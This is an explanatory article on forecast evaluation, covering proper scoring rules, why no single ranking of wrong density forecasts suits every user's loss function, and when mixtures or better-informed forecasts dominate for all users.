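# Why density forecasts have no single ranking across loss functions, and how the choice of loss shapes forecast evaluation

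## What is a density forecast, and how does a loss function judge it?

A density forecast is a full probability distribution for a quantity that is not yet known, such as tomorrow's rainfall or next month's return on a portfolio. Weather services, flood forecasters, banks and epidemiologists all issue density forecasts. They are useful because people making very different decisions can work from the same distribution, but this also makes them hard to grade. If one of several competing distributions is the true one, it serves every user best. Usually none of them is, and a forecast that serves one user well may serve another badly, because the two users are harmed by different mistakes. Statisticians use a loss function to describe how bad each mistake is for a user.

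A point forecast of the time it takes to drive to the airport gives one number, such as 40 minutes. An interval forecast gives a range and its probability, such as 32 to 48 minutes with probability 90%. A density forecast gives the whole distribution, such as a normal distribution with mean 40 and standard deviation 5, or N(40, 5²). Anyone who has the density can calculate the other two forecasts from it, along with much else, such as the 16% chance that the drive takes more than 45 minutes. In formulas, p(y) is the height of the density at the outcome y, and F(y) is its cumulative form, the probability of an outcome no larger than y.

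### From a forecast to a loss

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, traced how a density forecast leads to a loss. The forecast's user has a loss function L(a, y), which gives the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y. The action can be a prediction or another decision, such as how much insurance to buy. For the driver, it is the number of minutes to allow. Suppose that each minute she waits at the airport adds 1 to her loss and each minute she is late adds 9.

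She believes the forecast p, so she picks the action with the lowest expected loss under p:

a∗(p) = the action a that minimises ∫ L(a, y) p(y) dy.

Allowing one more minute adds 1 to her loss if she is early and reduces it by 9 if she is late. The expected increase and decrease balance when the chance of being late is 10%, so her best choice is the 90% quantile of the forecast. For N(40, 5²), that is 46.4 minutes, and her expected loss is 8.8 per trip.

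The actual drive, however, comes from the true density f, whatever she believes. Her real expected loss is

∫ L(a∗(p), y) f(y) dy.

If her travel time actually follows N(40, 10²), she arrives late on 26% of trips and loses 22.2 on average. If she had known the true density, she would have allowed 52.8 minutes and lost 17.5 on average. The forecast's error therefore adds about 4.6 to her average loss per trip.

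A forecast affects a user's loss only through the action the user takes. If a taxi firm quotes a fixed journey time and its loss is the squared difference between the quoted and actual times, it will quote the mean of its forecast density. Both densities have a mean of 40, so the firm quotes 40 either way, and the misstated spread doesn't increase the firm's loss. Diebold and colleagues call forecasts equivalent for a user when they lead that user to the same action.

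All this assumes that the user acts on the forecast as issued. A driver who keeps being late on a quarter of her trips might learn to allow 53 minutes whenever the forecast implies 46. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, study users who treat forecasts as signals to reinterpret. For outcomes with finitely many possible values, they proved that the most a user could gain by reinterpreting the forecasts equals the forecasts' calibration error. This error is the mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, measured here by the user's own loss. A badly calibrated forecast may therefore contain more useful information than its loss as issued suggests.

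### From a loss to a scoring rule

A scoring rule S(p, y) assigns a number to a forecast p and an outcome y. Lower scores are better here, though some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), use the opposite sign. The rule is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well.

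Every decision of the driver's kind supplies a scoring rule. Score the forecast by what it costs the person who acts on it:

S(p, y) = L(a∗(p), y).

This rule is always proper. The statisticians Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give the proof in one line. With E_f for an average over outcomes drawn from f,

E_f[S(p, Y)] = E_f[L(a∗(p), Y)] ≥ E_f[L(a∗(f), Y)] = E_f[S(f, Y)].

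The inequality holds because a∗(f) is by definition the best action when f is true. The proof requires only that a best action exists under L. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) applies this construction to epidemic forecasts. It starts with a loss that matters in the field, taken from an allocation problem, and uses the best action to turn that loss into a proper score.

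The converse also holds: every proper score is induced by some user's loss. Given a proper score, imagine a user whose action is to announce a distribution and whose loss is the score itself. Because the score is proper, the user's best action is to announce the distribution they believe, so their loss induces that same score. Foster and Hart prove this for finitely many outcomes, and *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) proves it for general ones. The result does not show that any real user has such a loss. Still, apart from technical conditions on the existence of best actions, all users agree about two forecasts exactly when all proper scores agree.

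Scores derived from real decisions are often proper but not strictly proper. The taxi firm's score depends only on the mean of the density. Someone who must guess whether it will rain, and loses 1 for a wrong guess, will guess rain whether the forecast chance is 51% or 99%, so the two forecasts earn the same score.

### The standard scores

Four scores recur throughout the subject. The last column shows what N(40, 5²) scores if the drive takes 50 minutes.

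| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −ln p(y) | 4.53 |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx | 7.26 minutes |
| Brier score, for the event "over 45 minutes" | (q − o)², with q the stated probability and o equal to 1 if the event happens, 0 if not | 0.71 |
| Quantile loss at level α = 0.9, for a stated quantile x | α(y − x) if y > x, otherwise (1 − α)(x − y) | 3.23 minutes |

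The log score is the negative log likelihood, and it uses only the density at the outcome. The CRPS uses the whole cumulative distribution F. It adds up, over all thresholds x, the squared gap between F and the step 1{y ≤ x}, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y. At each threshold, the squared gap is a Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most x, so the CRPS is the Brier score summed over all thresholds, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast puts all its probability on one value. The log score and the CRPS are strictly proper for densities with a finite mean, and the Brier score is strictly proper for the probability of a single event. The quantile loss depends on only one quantile of the forecast. The driver's loss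 is ten times the quantile loss at 0.9.

### Functionals and consistent scoring functions

A quantile, like the mean or the median, is a functional, a single number taken from a distribution. Many users receive only such a number, and then the loss has to fit the functional they asked for.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses a simulation to show that the ranking of forecasters can depend on the loss function. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true mean for the day. The "optimist" always answered 5, and the "pessimist" always answered 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the pessimist beat the statistician by 0.96 to 0.97. On relative error, which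 divides the absolute error by the forecast, the optimist beat the statistician by 0.87 to 0.97.

The statistician had perfect knowledge but reported the mean, which is the wrong number to report under absolute or relative error. Prices in this simulation are strongly skewed, so the median, which minimises expected absolute error, is only 0.455 times the mean. Gneiting added a forecaster who had the same knowledge as the statistician but reported the best number for each loss. This forecaster scored 0.86 on absolute error and 0.75 on relative error, better than all three of the others.

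A loss for point forecasts is a consistent scoring function for a functional if reporting that functional of the true distribution gives the lowest expected loss. It is strictly consistent if every other report gives a higher expected loss. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median, and quantile loss for the chosen quantile. A functional is called elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function, and some functionals do not. Here we reverse the decision chain, starting with the functional and looking for losses that make reporting it the best action. A consistent scoring function therefore also gives a proper score for whole densities when we apply it to the functional computed from the forecast density.

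### Why a score has to be proper

Scoring a forecast by the density it placed on the outcome, without taking the logarithm, can favor a wrong forecast over the true distribution. Suppose the truth is N(0, 1) and a rival forecast is N(0, 0.5²), with half the correct standard deviation. The expected density at the outcome is 0.357 for the rival and 0.282 for the truth.

For a normal forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the expected credit is 1/√(2π(1 + s²)). It rises towards 0.399 as s shrinks, though no density reaches that limit. A forecaster can therefore improve the expected score by claiming near-certainty about the most likely value, however uncertain the outcome really is. The next table gives expected scores for the same two forecasts, with the credit entered as a negative loss.

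| Expected score (lower is better) | Truth, N(0, 1) | Rival, N(0, 0.5²) |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the density at the outcome | −0.282 | −0.357 |
| Log score | 1.419 | 2.226 |
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.610 |
| Quantile loss at level 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.222 |
| Squared error of the mean | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the first score puts the rival ahead. The last is proper but not strictly so, hence the tie.

The fault also appears in a simulation. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products whose lifetime is the sum of three random parts. Two of their forecasters, Hannah and Penny, know the first two parts. Hannah states the correct distribution for the third, while Penny states one with half the true mean. Minus the density at the outcome, for which lower is better, averages −0.670 for Penny and −0.502 for Hannah, so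 Penny scores better despite her wrong distribution. The log score (0.992 for Hannah, 1.290 for Penny) and the CRPS (0.495 and 0.576) correctly rank Hannah first.

The early argument for proper scores was that they encourage honesty, since a forecaster judged by an improper score can do better by reporting something other than her beliefs. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that strictly proper scores are preferable even when no human is involved, as in choosing a model's parameters, because a search under an improper score can move away from the true distribution.

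Another reason comes from the decision chain. Every loss function induces a proper score, so an improper score cannot be the loss of anyone who believes the forecast and acts optimally on it. *Properization* (2018) describes how to repair an improper score by replacing each forecast p, before scoring it, with whichever forecast would score best if p were true. This requires a best forecast to exist, but there is none for the credit score above, because a narrower density always scores better.

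Properness is a minimum requirement because it guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can still rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data.

### Averages, rankings and partial orders

Computing the expected scores in the table requires the true density f, which nobody observes outside a simulation. In practice, we score each forecast on a single outcome, which is weak evidence of its quality. If the truth is N(0, 1) and the rival forecast is N(0, 0.5²), the rival gets the better log score whenever the outcome lies within 0.68 of zero, which happens slightly more than half the time. The true density still scores better by 0.81 on average, because the rival does much worse on the remaining outcomes. The gap on a single day has a standard deviation of 2.1. Over 100 independent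 days, the standard error of the average gap falls to 0.21, so the true density is very likely to have the better average score.

Evaluators therefore average a score over many forecasts and outcomes and prefer the forecaster with the lower average. This average estimates the forecaster's average expected loss over the whole period, even if the true density f changes from day to day, as it does in weather or finance. Evaluators don't need to reconstruct f for any single day.

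Averaging one score in this way ranks all forecasters, allowing ties. Requiring several users with different losses to agree gives a weaker ordering. One forecast dominates another if it does at least as well under every loss in a stated class. Dominance is transitive, but it is only a partial order, because for some pairs neither forecast dominates the other. Adding losses to the class can leave more pairs unordered, but never fewer. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) applies dominance to point forecasts, using the class of all scoring functions consistent for the requested functional.

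Two more forecasters from the product-lifetime experiment make such a pair. Muli knows only the first part of each lifetime but correctly states the distribution of the rest. Omar knows the first two parts but expects the third to be three times its average length. Muli has the better CRPS (0.949 against 1.001), while Omar has the better log score (1.429 against 1.858). Hannah beats both on either score, so under a class containing only these two scores, she ranks above Muli and Omar, who are unordered relative to each other. Taggart and colleagues also compared the forecasters threshold by threshold, using the Brier score for failure within a given number of months. Users whose decisions depend on failure within about the first six months should prefer Omar, and users who look beyond seven months should prefer Muli.

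## Why is there no order of wrong density forecasts that every user accepts?

The log score and the CRPS rank Muli and Omar, the last two forecasters in the product-lifetime experiment, differently. In their 1997 paper, Diebold and colleagues proved that no summary can provide a ranking that every user would accept. They had looked for a single number D(p) for each forecast, calculated from past forecasts and outcomes, such that all users would prefer the forecast with the lower number.

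Their proposition takes a true density f and the best action a∗(p) of a user who believes the forecast p. No score D exists such that, for all forecast densities p_j and p_k different from f and for all loss functions L,

D(p_j) ≥ D(p_k) exactly when E_f[L(a∗(p_j), Y)] ≥ E_f[L(a∗(p_k), Y)].

No single D ranks every pair of wrong forecasts correctly for every loss function. The result does not rule out that all users agree on the order of some pairs. To prove the proposition, Diebold and colleagues needed only one true density f and one pair of forecasts that two users rank differently, because D can put the pair in only one order. More data would not help, since D fails even for an evaluator who knows f exactly.

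### The counterexample and its arithmetic

In one example, the true density is N(0, 1), and the two wrong forecasts are j = N(0, 2) and k = N(1, 1). User 1 predicts Y with loss (y − a)², and User 2 predicts Y² with loss (y² − a)², where y is the realized value of Y and a is the user's prediction.

User 1's best action is the mean of the forecast. User 2's best action is the expected value of Y² under the forecast, which equals the forecast's variance plus its squared mean. Under the true distribution, Y² has mean 1 and variance 2. An action a therefore gives user 1 an average loss of 1 + a² and user 2 an average loss of 2 + (a − 1)².

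Diebold and colleagues conclude that user 1 prefers j and user 2 prefers k. They are right about user 1, but whether they are right about user 2 depends on what the 2 in N(0, 2) stands for.

| | j, if 2 is the variance | j, if 2 is the standard deviation | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1's action | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| User 1's expected loss | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| User 2's action | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| User 2's expected loss | 3 | 11 | 3 |

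The 2 in forecast j is usually read as a variance. Both forecasts then imply an expected Y² of 2, so user 2 takes the same action under either, and the forecasts tie with an expected loss of 3. The example produces a reversal only if the 2 is a standard deviation, which gives user 2 an expected loss of 11 under j and 3 under k. User 2 prefers k only when j's variance exceeds 2, and below that both users prefer j.

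The proof still holds despite the tie. Because the proposition uses "exactly when", D must give two forecasts the same score if a user expects equal losses from them. But user 1 strictly prefers one of the two, which requires different scores, so no D can meet both requirements.

But this makes the proposition too easy to prove. By the same standard, D would fail even if one of the forecasts were the truth. The taxi firm needs only the mean journey time, so it is indifferent between the true density and a wrong one with the same mean, while the driver prefers the true one. A more reasonable requirement is that a lower D never leaves any user worse off. A tie doesn't violate that, so showing that D can't meet it takes two users with strictly opposite preferences.

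We can get the disagreement from the same forecasts by choosing a different second user. Suppose she loses 1 if the outcome falls below −2 and can buy full insurance for 0.04. Under forecast j, with variance 2, the chance of that loss is 7.9%, so she buys the insurance and pays 0.04. Under forecast k, the chance is 0.1%, so she goes without, and her true expected loss is 0.023. She therefore does better with k, while user 1 does better with j. The conclusion holds whether the 2 in N(0, 2) is the variance or the standard deviation.

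### Some wrong forecasts do beat others for everyone

The journal version, *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998), repeats the example and concludes that "there is no way to rank two incorrect density forecasts" so that all users agree. This is too strong as a statement about every pair of incorrect forecasts.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 30%, and one forecaster states 40% while another states 60%. Each user can pay c to avoid a loss of 1 if it rains, and pays whenever the stated chance exceeds c. If c is below 0.4 or above 0.6, both forecasts lead to the same decision. If c is between 0.4 and 0.6, the user pays with the 60% forecast but not with the 40% forecast, and not paying is right because the true chance is only 30%. So none of these users does worse with the 40% forecast.

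If the forecasts are instead 20% and 40%, on opposite sides of the true 30%, two users can disagree about which is better even though both miss by ten points. A user with c = 0.25 should pay, but only the 40% forecast leads her to do so. The 20% forecast is better for a user with c = 0.35, who should not pay but would if she used the 40% forecast.

With a yes-or-no outcome, then, the pairs of forecasts that every user ranks in the same order are those on the same side of the true probability. If the true probability is 30%, two forecasts picked at random between 0 and 100% fall on the same side of it 58% of the time.

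The same idea carries over to whole densities once "between" has the right meaning. A mixture of f and q, written λf + (1 − λ)q with λ between 0 and 1, is the density of an outcome that comes from f with probability λ and from q otherwise. For a fixed truth f,

p does at least as well as q under every loss exactly when p is a mixture of f and q.

This assumes that expected losses are finite and that each user always takes the same action when given the same forecast. It includes the familiar case λ = 1, in which p is the true density and no other forecast gives any user a lower expected loss.

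### Why a mixture wins

Let a_p and a_q be a user's best actions under p and q, and write E_f L(a) for the expected loss of action a when the outcome comes from f. Since a_q is best under q,

E_q L(a_q) ≤ E_q L(a_p).

Since a_p is best under p, and p is the mixture,

λE_f L(a_p) + (1 − λ)E_q L(a_p) ≤ λE_f L(a_q) + (1 − λ)E_q L(a_q).

Multiply the first inequality by 1 − λ and add it to the second. All the terms in q cancel, leaving

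λE_f L(a_p) ≤ λE_f L(a_q).

If λ is above zero, dividing by it gives the result. If λ is zero, p and q are the same forecast. Switching from a_q to a_p looks no better than neutral under q but worthwhile under the mixture, so the benefit must come from the mixture's true component.

The argument holds for any loss function, so it covers every user. Some users gain strictly, because under a strictly proper score both inequalities are strict whenever p and q differ and λ is above zero.

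### Why nothing else does

If p is not a mixture of f and q, it lies off the line segment between them. The separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result about convex sets, then gives a bounded function g(y) whose expected value is negative under p and positive under both f and q.

Suppose a user is offered a bet on which she loses g(y), where a negative loss is a gain. If she declines, she loses nothing. If she believes p, she accepts the bet, and her true expected loss is positive. If she believes q, she declines, so she is strictly better off with q. Therefore p is not better than q for every user.

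Diebold and colleagues assume that every user has a single best action, and they note that a strictly convex loss on a compact set of actions guarantees this. A bet with two actions can violate the assumption, because a user who is exactly indifferent has two best actions. To satisfy it, we can let her choose any stake a from 0 to 1 and lose a·g(y) + a², which is strictly convex in a. She still stakes nothing under q, but under p she stakes a positive amount, and both terms of her true expected loss are then positive.

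The insurance problem is a good test of what "closer to the truth" means. Let the truth again be N(0, 1) and the poor forecast N(1, 1). A forecaster can go halfway from one to the other by mixing the two densities in equal parts, or by moving the mean halfway and issuing N(0.5, 1). The table gives the true expected losses of the original two users and of a third, who loses 1 if the outcome lands between 0 and 1 and can insure against this for 0.36.

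| Forecast | User 1 | User 2 | Insurance user |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 0.341 |
| Half N(0, 1), half N(1, 1) | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.341 |
| N(0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 2.06 | 0.360 |

For users 1 and 2, N(0.5, 1) is at least as good as the mixture. But under N(0.5, 1), the interval from 0 to 1 has a probability of 38%, compared with 34% under both the true distribution and N(1, 1). The insurance user therefore buys cover that isn't worth its price. She would have done better with N(1, 1), even though its mean is twice as far from the true mean. The mixture never leaves any user worse off than N(1, 1) would.

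If the truth is normal, no two different wrong normal forecasts have an order that all users accept, because a mixture of two different normal densities is never normal. The verbal claim about two incorrect forecasts therefore holds for every pair in that family. More generally, exceptions to the claim are rare once there are more than two possible outcomes. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and those that beat q for every user lie on one line segment inside it, so two wrong forecasts picked at random from the triangle will almost never have an agreed order.

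*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) warns that strict properness identifies the true distribution but in general guarantees nothing about forecasts near it. The mixture result gives a limited exception, since under every proper score a forecast improves, or at least gets no worse, as it moves along the straight line to the true distribution. The warning still applies to forecasts off that line.

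### Earlier forms of the result

The first half of the result, that mixtures score better, predates the paper it corrects. It grew out of a dispute in the 1980s about whether a good scoring rule should reward closeness to the truth. Friedman (1983), in *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, called a rule effective if the expected score always improves as the forecast gets closer to the true distribution, by some measure of distance. He showed that the quadratic and spherical scores are each effective under their own measure of distance. The quadratic score extends the Brier score to several outcomes, and the spherical score divides the probability given to the outcome that occurred by the length of the whole probability vector.

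Robert Nau replied in *Should Scoring Rules be "Effective"?* (1985) that effectiveness does not add what Friedman wanted from it, because strictly proper scores already improve steadily as a forecast moves in a straight line to the truth. Effectiveness instead adds a transitivity property, which Nau found hard to justify by how people behave. Any distance imposes such conditions. For example, if p is nearer to q than to r, and r is nearer to p than to q, then q must be nearer to p than to r. Nau showed that the log score violates the transitivity property, so no distance makes it effective.

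No single distance makes every proper score effective, because the log score is not effective under any distance. If such a distance existed, the evaluator could rank all forecasts by it and every user would agree.

Fissler and Ziegel (2017) extended Nau's argument to point forecasts in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*. They combined the same two optimality inequalities to show that the expected score falls along a path from the reported value to the true one. The path consists of the functional's values as the true density gets more weight in a mixture with the forecast density. When the functional is a single number, such as a mean, the path runs along the number line. A report that lies between the truth and another report then has a lower expected score than that other report, a property called order sensitivity. Ehm and colleagues proved this property for all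 suitably regular scoring functions that are consistent for a quantile or an expectile (the mean is an expectile).

These results explain why some wrong forecasts can be ranked when only certain users are considered. Users as a whole do not agree on how to rank N(0.5, 1) and N(1, 1). But some users need only the mean, so the rest of the density does not affect them. If their losses are consistent for the mean, N(0.5, 1) always does at least as well as N(1, 1), because 0.5 lies between 1 and the true mean of 0.

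This narrower agreement does not hold for reports on opposite sides of the truth. Fissler and Ziegel found that the closer report is guaranteed to have the lower expected loss only in special cases. For the mean, squared error is essentially the only scoring function with this property. For quantiles, under fairly general conditions, no scoring function has it.

The example of the driver to the airport shows why. Her expected loss is 22.2 if she allows 6.4 minutes less than the best amount, and 20.3 if she allows 6.4 minutes more. The two errors are the same size, but being late is worse for her than waiting.

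### Overshooting the truth

The economics of information has a result similar to the mixture result, with a person's belief before some news as the poor forecast and the belief that the news justifies as the truth. She underreacts if she moves only part of the way from the first belief to the second, which makes her new belief a mixture of the two, and overreacts if she moves too far. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, compares the two mistakes and credits earlier work by Morris and Shin and by Braghieri for the finding that underreaction never makes news worse than no news. If a person overreacts, the loss from news can be as large as one likes, depending on the decision problem.

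His example is a bet that wins 20 if an event happens and loses 30 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only when the chance of the event is above 60%. The person starts out believing the chance is 50%. A favorable signal justifies raising that to 56.25%, which is still too low to bet. She overreacts, moves to 62.5% and takes the bet, which loses 1.875 on average. If she had ignored the signal, she would have lost nothing. Her new belief is as far from the justified one as her old belief was, but on the other side. The loss grows in proportion to the stakes.

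An underreacting person would have stopped short of 56.25% and declined. The mixture result shows that she is safe after every possible signal, not just on average, because her belief always lies between the old one and the correct one.

The guarantee applies only when news is compared with no news. Whitmeyer gives the same bet to a person who always moves exactly halfway from 50% to the correct belief. One source of information leads to correct beliefs of 0 or 75%, the second with probability two thirds. Halfway from 50% to 75% is 62.5%, so she bets when she should and gains 5 on average. A more detailed source splits the 75% case equally into 62.5% and 87.5%. She fails to bet in the 62.5% case, because she moves only to 56.25%, and her average gain drops to 4.58, so the better information leaves her worse off. Two imperfect forecasters can differ in the same way, one with richer data and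 the other with data that suits her errors, so richer data alone does not determine which forecaster is better.

Morris and Shin, in *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty*, studied the more general case of a person who misunderstands how signals relate to the facts. They found the exact condition under which the misread signals still have value in every decision problem. Ranking wrong density forecasts for all users likewise requires a comparison that holds in every decision problem.

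### How good is the comparison with Arrow's theorem?

In a footnote, Diebold and colleagues call their result analogous to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. They describe D as effectively a social welfare function, a rule that combines many people's preferences into a single ranking. In this analogy, the users correspond to voters and the forecasts to candidates.

Arrow considered rules that turn any set of voters' rankings into one complete and transitive ranking. He required the rule to follow the voters whenever they are unanimous, and to rank any two candidates using only the voters' rankings of those two. He proved that with at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one voter's preferences always prevail.

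The requirement on D is far stricter, because D has to agree with every user about every pair. Two voters who rank two candidates differently are enough to make that impossible, so a single example proves the result. Arrow's impossibility doesn't arise with two candidates, since majority rule then satisfies all his conditions. He assumed disagreement and showed how hard it is to resolve fairly, whereas Diebold and colleagues showed that disagreement exists. The analogy is right in spirit, but it makes their result sound deeper than it is and the evaluator's position look worse than it is.

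Without a complete ranking that every user accepts, an evaluator has two options. The first is to rank one forecast above another only when all users agree. This gives a consistent partial order, which the mixture result describes completely for a fixed truth f. Users agree on the order of two forecasts only if both lie on the same straight line running out from f, in which case the nearer one is better. Only f itself ranks above every other forecast. This order never favors one user at another's expense, but it leaves most pairs unranked.

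The other way is to weight each user's losses and add them up, which ranks every pair of forecasts. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers rules that use only the order in which each voter ranks the candidates, while losses also measure how much each user gains or suffers. The resulting ranking depends heavily on the weights.

If the outcome in the version of the counterexample where 2 is a standard deviation is a length in millimetres, equal weights give j a total loss of 12 and k a total loss of 5, so k ranks higher. When the same lengths are measured in centimetres, User 1's losses shrink by a factor of 100, because they are squares of lengths, and User 2's shrink by a factor of 10,000, because they are fourth powers. The totals become 0.0111 for j and 0.0203 for k, so j now ranks higher, although neither user's preferences have changed. Equal weights are therefore no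 more neutral than any others until someone has shown that one unit of loss means the same to both users.

The weighted total is also the loss of a possible user who faces both decision problems at once. Adding up losses therefore replaces many users with a single composite one. The standard scores can be read in a similar way. Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015) explain in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a scoring rule amounts to a weighted average of the utilities of different people who rely on a public forecast.

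Diebold and colleagues took neither route in 1997. Since the true density serves every user, they instead tested whether a forecast is correct. Two decades later, Diebold was more relaxed about ranking. In *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) recommend density forecasts over interval forecasts partly because proper scores such as the log score make densities easy to compare. This is compatible with the earlier proposition. The log score ranks any two forecasts, ties aside, but a user with a different loss may have good reason to reverse that ranking.

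## When do all users agree, and why do real forecasts seldom qualify?

Hannah, the best forecaster in the product-lifetime experiment, beat the others on both the log score and the CRPS. Users with any other loss function would also have done at least as well, on average, with her forecasts as with anyone else's, because she knew at least as much about each product as her rivals did and stated the correct distribution given what she knew. When one forecaster meets both conditions, all users agree on who is best. Real forecasters seldom meet them, because they have different sources of information, use models that are partly wrong and estimate those models from limited data.

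### The correct density is best for every loss

The correct density is the best forecast for every loss function, provided a best action exists. A user who acts on the true density takes the action with the lowest expected loss, so no other forecast can give her a lower one. This inequality also makes scores based on decisions proper.

Diebold and colleagues credit Granger and Pesaran (1996) with independently reaching a similar result for probability forecasts of discrete outcomes. Their paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, proposed judging forecasts by the average value that a decision maker actually gets from using them. By that measure, too, a decision maker can do no better than to act on the correct probabilities.

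The result does not define "the true density". If a coin has landed under a cup, the probability of heads is one half for someone who hasn't looked and zero or one for someone who has. Two forecasters with different information can therefore issue different densities for the same outcome and both be correct.

### Correct forecasts from nested information

Suppose the drive to the airport takes N(35, 5²) minutes on quiet days and N(45, 5²) on busy days, and half of all days are busy. One forecaster knows in advance which kind of day it will be and issues the matching density. Another doesn't know and issues an equal mixture of the two every day. Travel times over all days follow that mixture, so both forecasts are correct given what each forecaster knows.

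The driver is better off with the first forecaster. With those forecasts, she allows 41.4 minutes on quiet days and 51.4 on busy ones, and loses 8.8 per trip on average. With the mixture, she allows 49.2 minutes every day and loses 12.0. The taxi firm, which quotes the mean, has an average squared error of 25 with the first forecaster and 50 with the mixture.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that this holds in general. An information set is everything a forecaster knows when issuing the forecast. Holzmann and Eulert call a forecast ideal if it equals the conditional distribution of the outcome given that set. Suppose an information set 𝒢 contains a smaller set ℱ. Let f_𝒢 be the ideal forecast based on 𝒢, and let p_ℱ be any forecast based on ℱ.

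Someone who knows 𝒢 also knows ℱ, and can therefore work out p_ℱ. Given 𝒢, then, p_ℱ is a fixed density and the outcome is drawn from f_𝒢. For any proper score S, it follows that

E[S(f_𝒢, Y) | 𝒢] ≤ E[S(p_ℱ, Y) | 𝒢].

This holds on every single occasion. Averaging both sides over all occasions gives

E[S(f_𝒢, Y)] ≤ E[S(p_ℱ, Y)].

Every user's loss induces a proper score, so every user does at least as well with f_𝒢. The better-informed user could always have taken the same action as the less-informed one, so her own choice can't be worse.

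The theorem requires only the better-informed forecaster to be correct. Hannah beats Muli, who had less information but used it properly, and she beats Penny and Omar, who knew as much as she did but misjudged the last part of each lifetime. The theorem does not rank Muli and Omar, because Omar had more information but made an error.

An ideal forecast also beats a rival that has extra information, provided that information doesn't help predict the outcome. Tsyplakov (2014), in *Theoretical guidelines for a partially informed forecast examiner*, gives the example of the Roman augurs, who foretold events from the behavior of birds. If the birds have nothing to do with the outcome, a forecast that was ideal without them is still ideal for someone who has watched them, so it beats the augur's forecast. In another of Tsyplakov's examples, a forecaster takes the correct normal density, shifts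 its center by random noise and widens it to allow for the noise. If the noise has the same variance as the unpredictable part of the outcome, the shifted forecast is worse by 0.35 on the log score.

Extra information doesn't necessarily help every user. Under a strictly proper score, two ideal forecasts tie only if they give the same density on practically every occasion. But two different densities can be equally good for a user who needs only one number from them. Holzmann and Eulert construct a case in which extra information changes the whole distribution but leaves one quantile unchanged. The driver would face such a case on a road where travel times are N(40, 5²) on half the days and N(33.6, 10²) on the rest. The 90% quantile is 46.4 minutes on both kinds of day, so she gains nothing from knowing which kind it is. The same information reduces the taxi firm's expected squared error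 by about 10 squared minutes.

### What ignorance costs and what error costs

Tsyplakov also splits the expected score of any forecast into two parts. Suppose we replace a forecast by its recalibrated version, which is the correct density given the forecast itself. Then

expected score = expected score of the recalibrated version + cost of miscalibration.

The first part depends on how much information the forecast contains. The second part is zero if the forecast equals its recalibrated version. This property is called auto-calibration, and every ideal forecast has it.

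The split explains why the log score and the CRPS disagreed about Muli and Omar. Omar's forecasts reveal the first two parts of each lifetime, so recalibrating them produces Hannah's forecasts. He therefore scores worse than Hannah only because he is miscalibrated. Muli is calibrated, so he scores worse than her only because he lacks information. The table uses the average scores from the simulation by Taggart and colleagues.

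| | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Hannah | 0.992 | 0.495 |
| Added by Muli's missing information | 0.866 | 0.454 |
| Added by Omar's miscalibration | 0.437 | 0.506 |

The log score penalizes Muli's ignorance twice as much as Omar's error, while the CRPS penalizes the error slightly more. Under any proper score, both penalties are zero or greater, but their ratio varies by score. A forecaster who does better than the others on both, as Hannah does, ranks first under every proper score.

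### Different sources and Blackwell's order

Two forecasters with separate sources may each know something that the other doesn't. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as useful as another in every decision problem. He compared experiments, meaning signals whose distribution depends on an unknown state of the world. One experiment is at least as useful as another for everyone exactly when adding noise that doesn't depend on the state to the first signal can reproduce the second. A user who holds the first signal could add the noise herself, so she can't be worse off than someone who holds only the second.

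DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, applied this idea to forecasters who state the probability of an event such as rain. Write g_A(p | y) for how often forecaster A states p when the outcome is y, and g_B(q | y) for the same frequency for B. A's forecasts are sufficient for B's if there are probabilities h(q | p), not depending on y, such that

g_B(q | y) = Σ_p h(q | p) g_A(p | y).

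Someone who has only A's forecast p could then draw a number q with probabilities h(q | p), and q would be as informative about rain as B's forecast. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) restates the condition as a conditional expectation. On the days when B states a given probability, the frequency of rain must equal the average of the rain frequencies associated with A's forecasts on those days.

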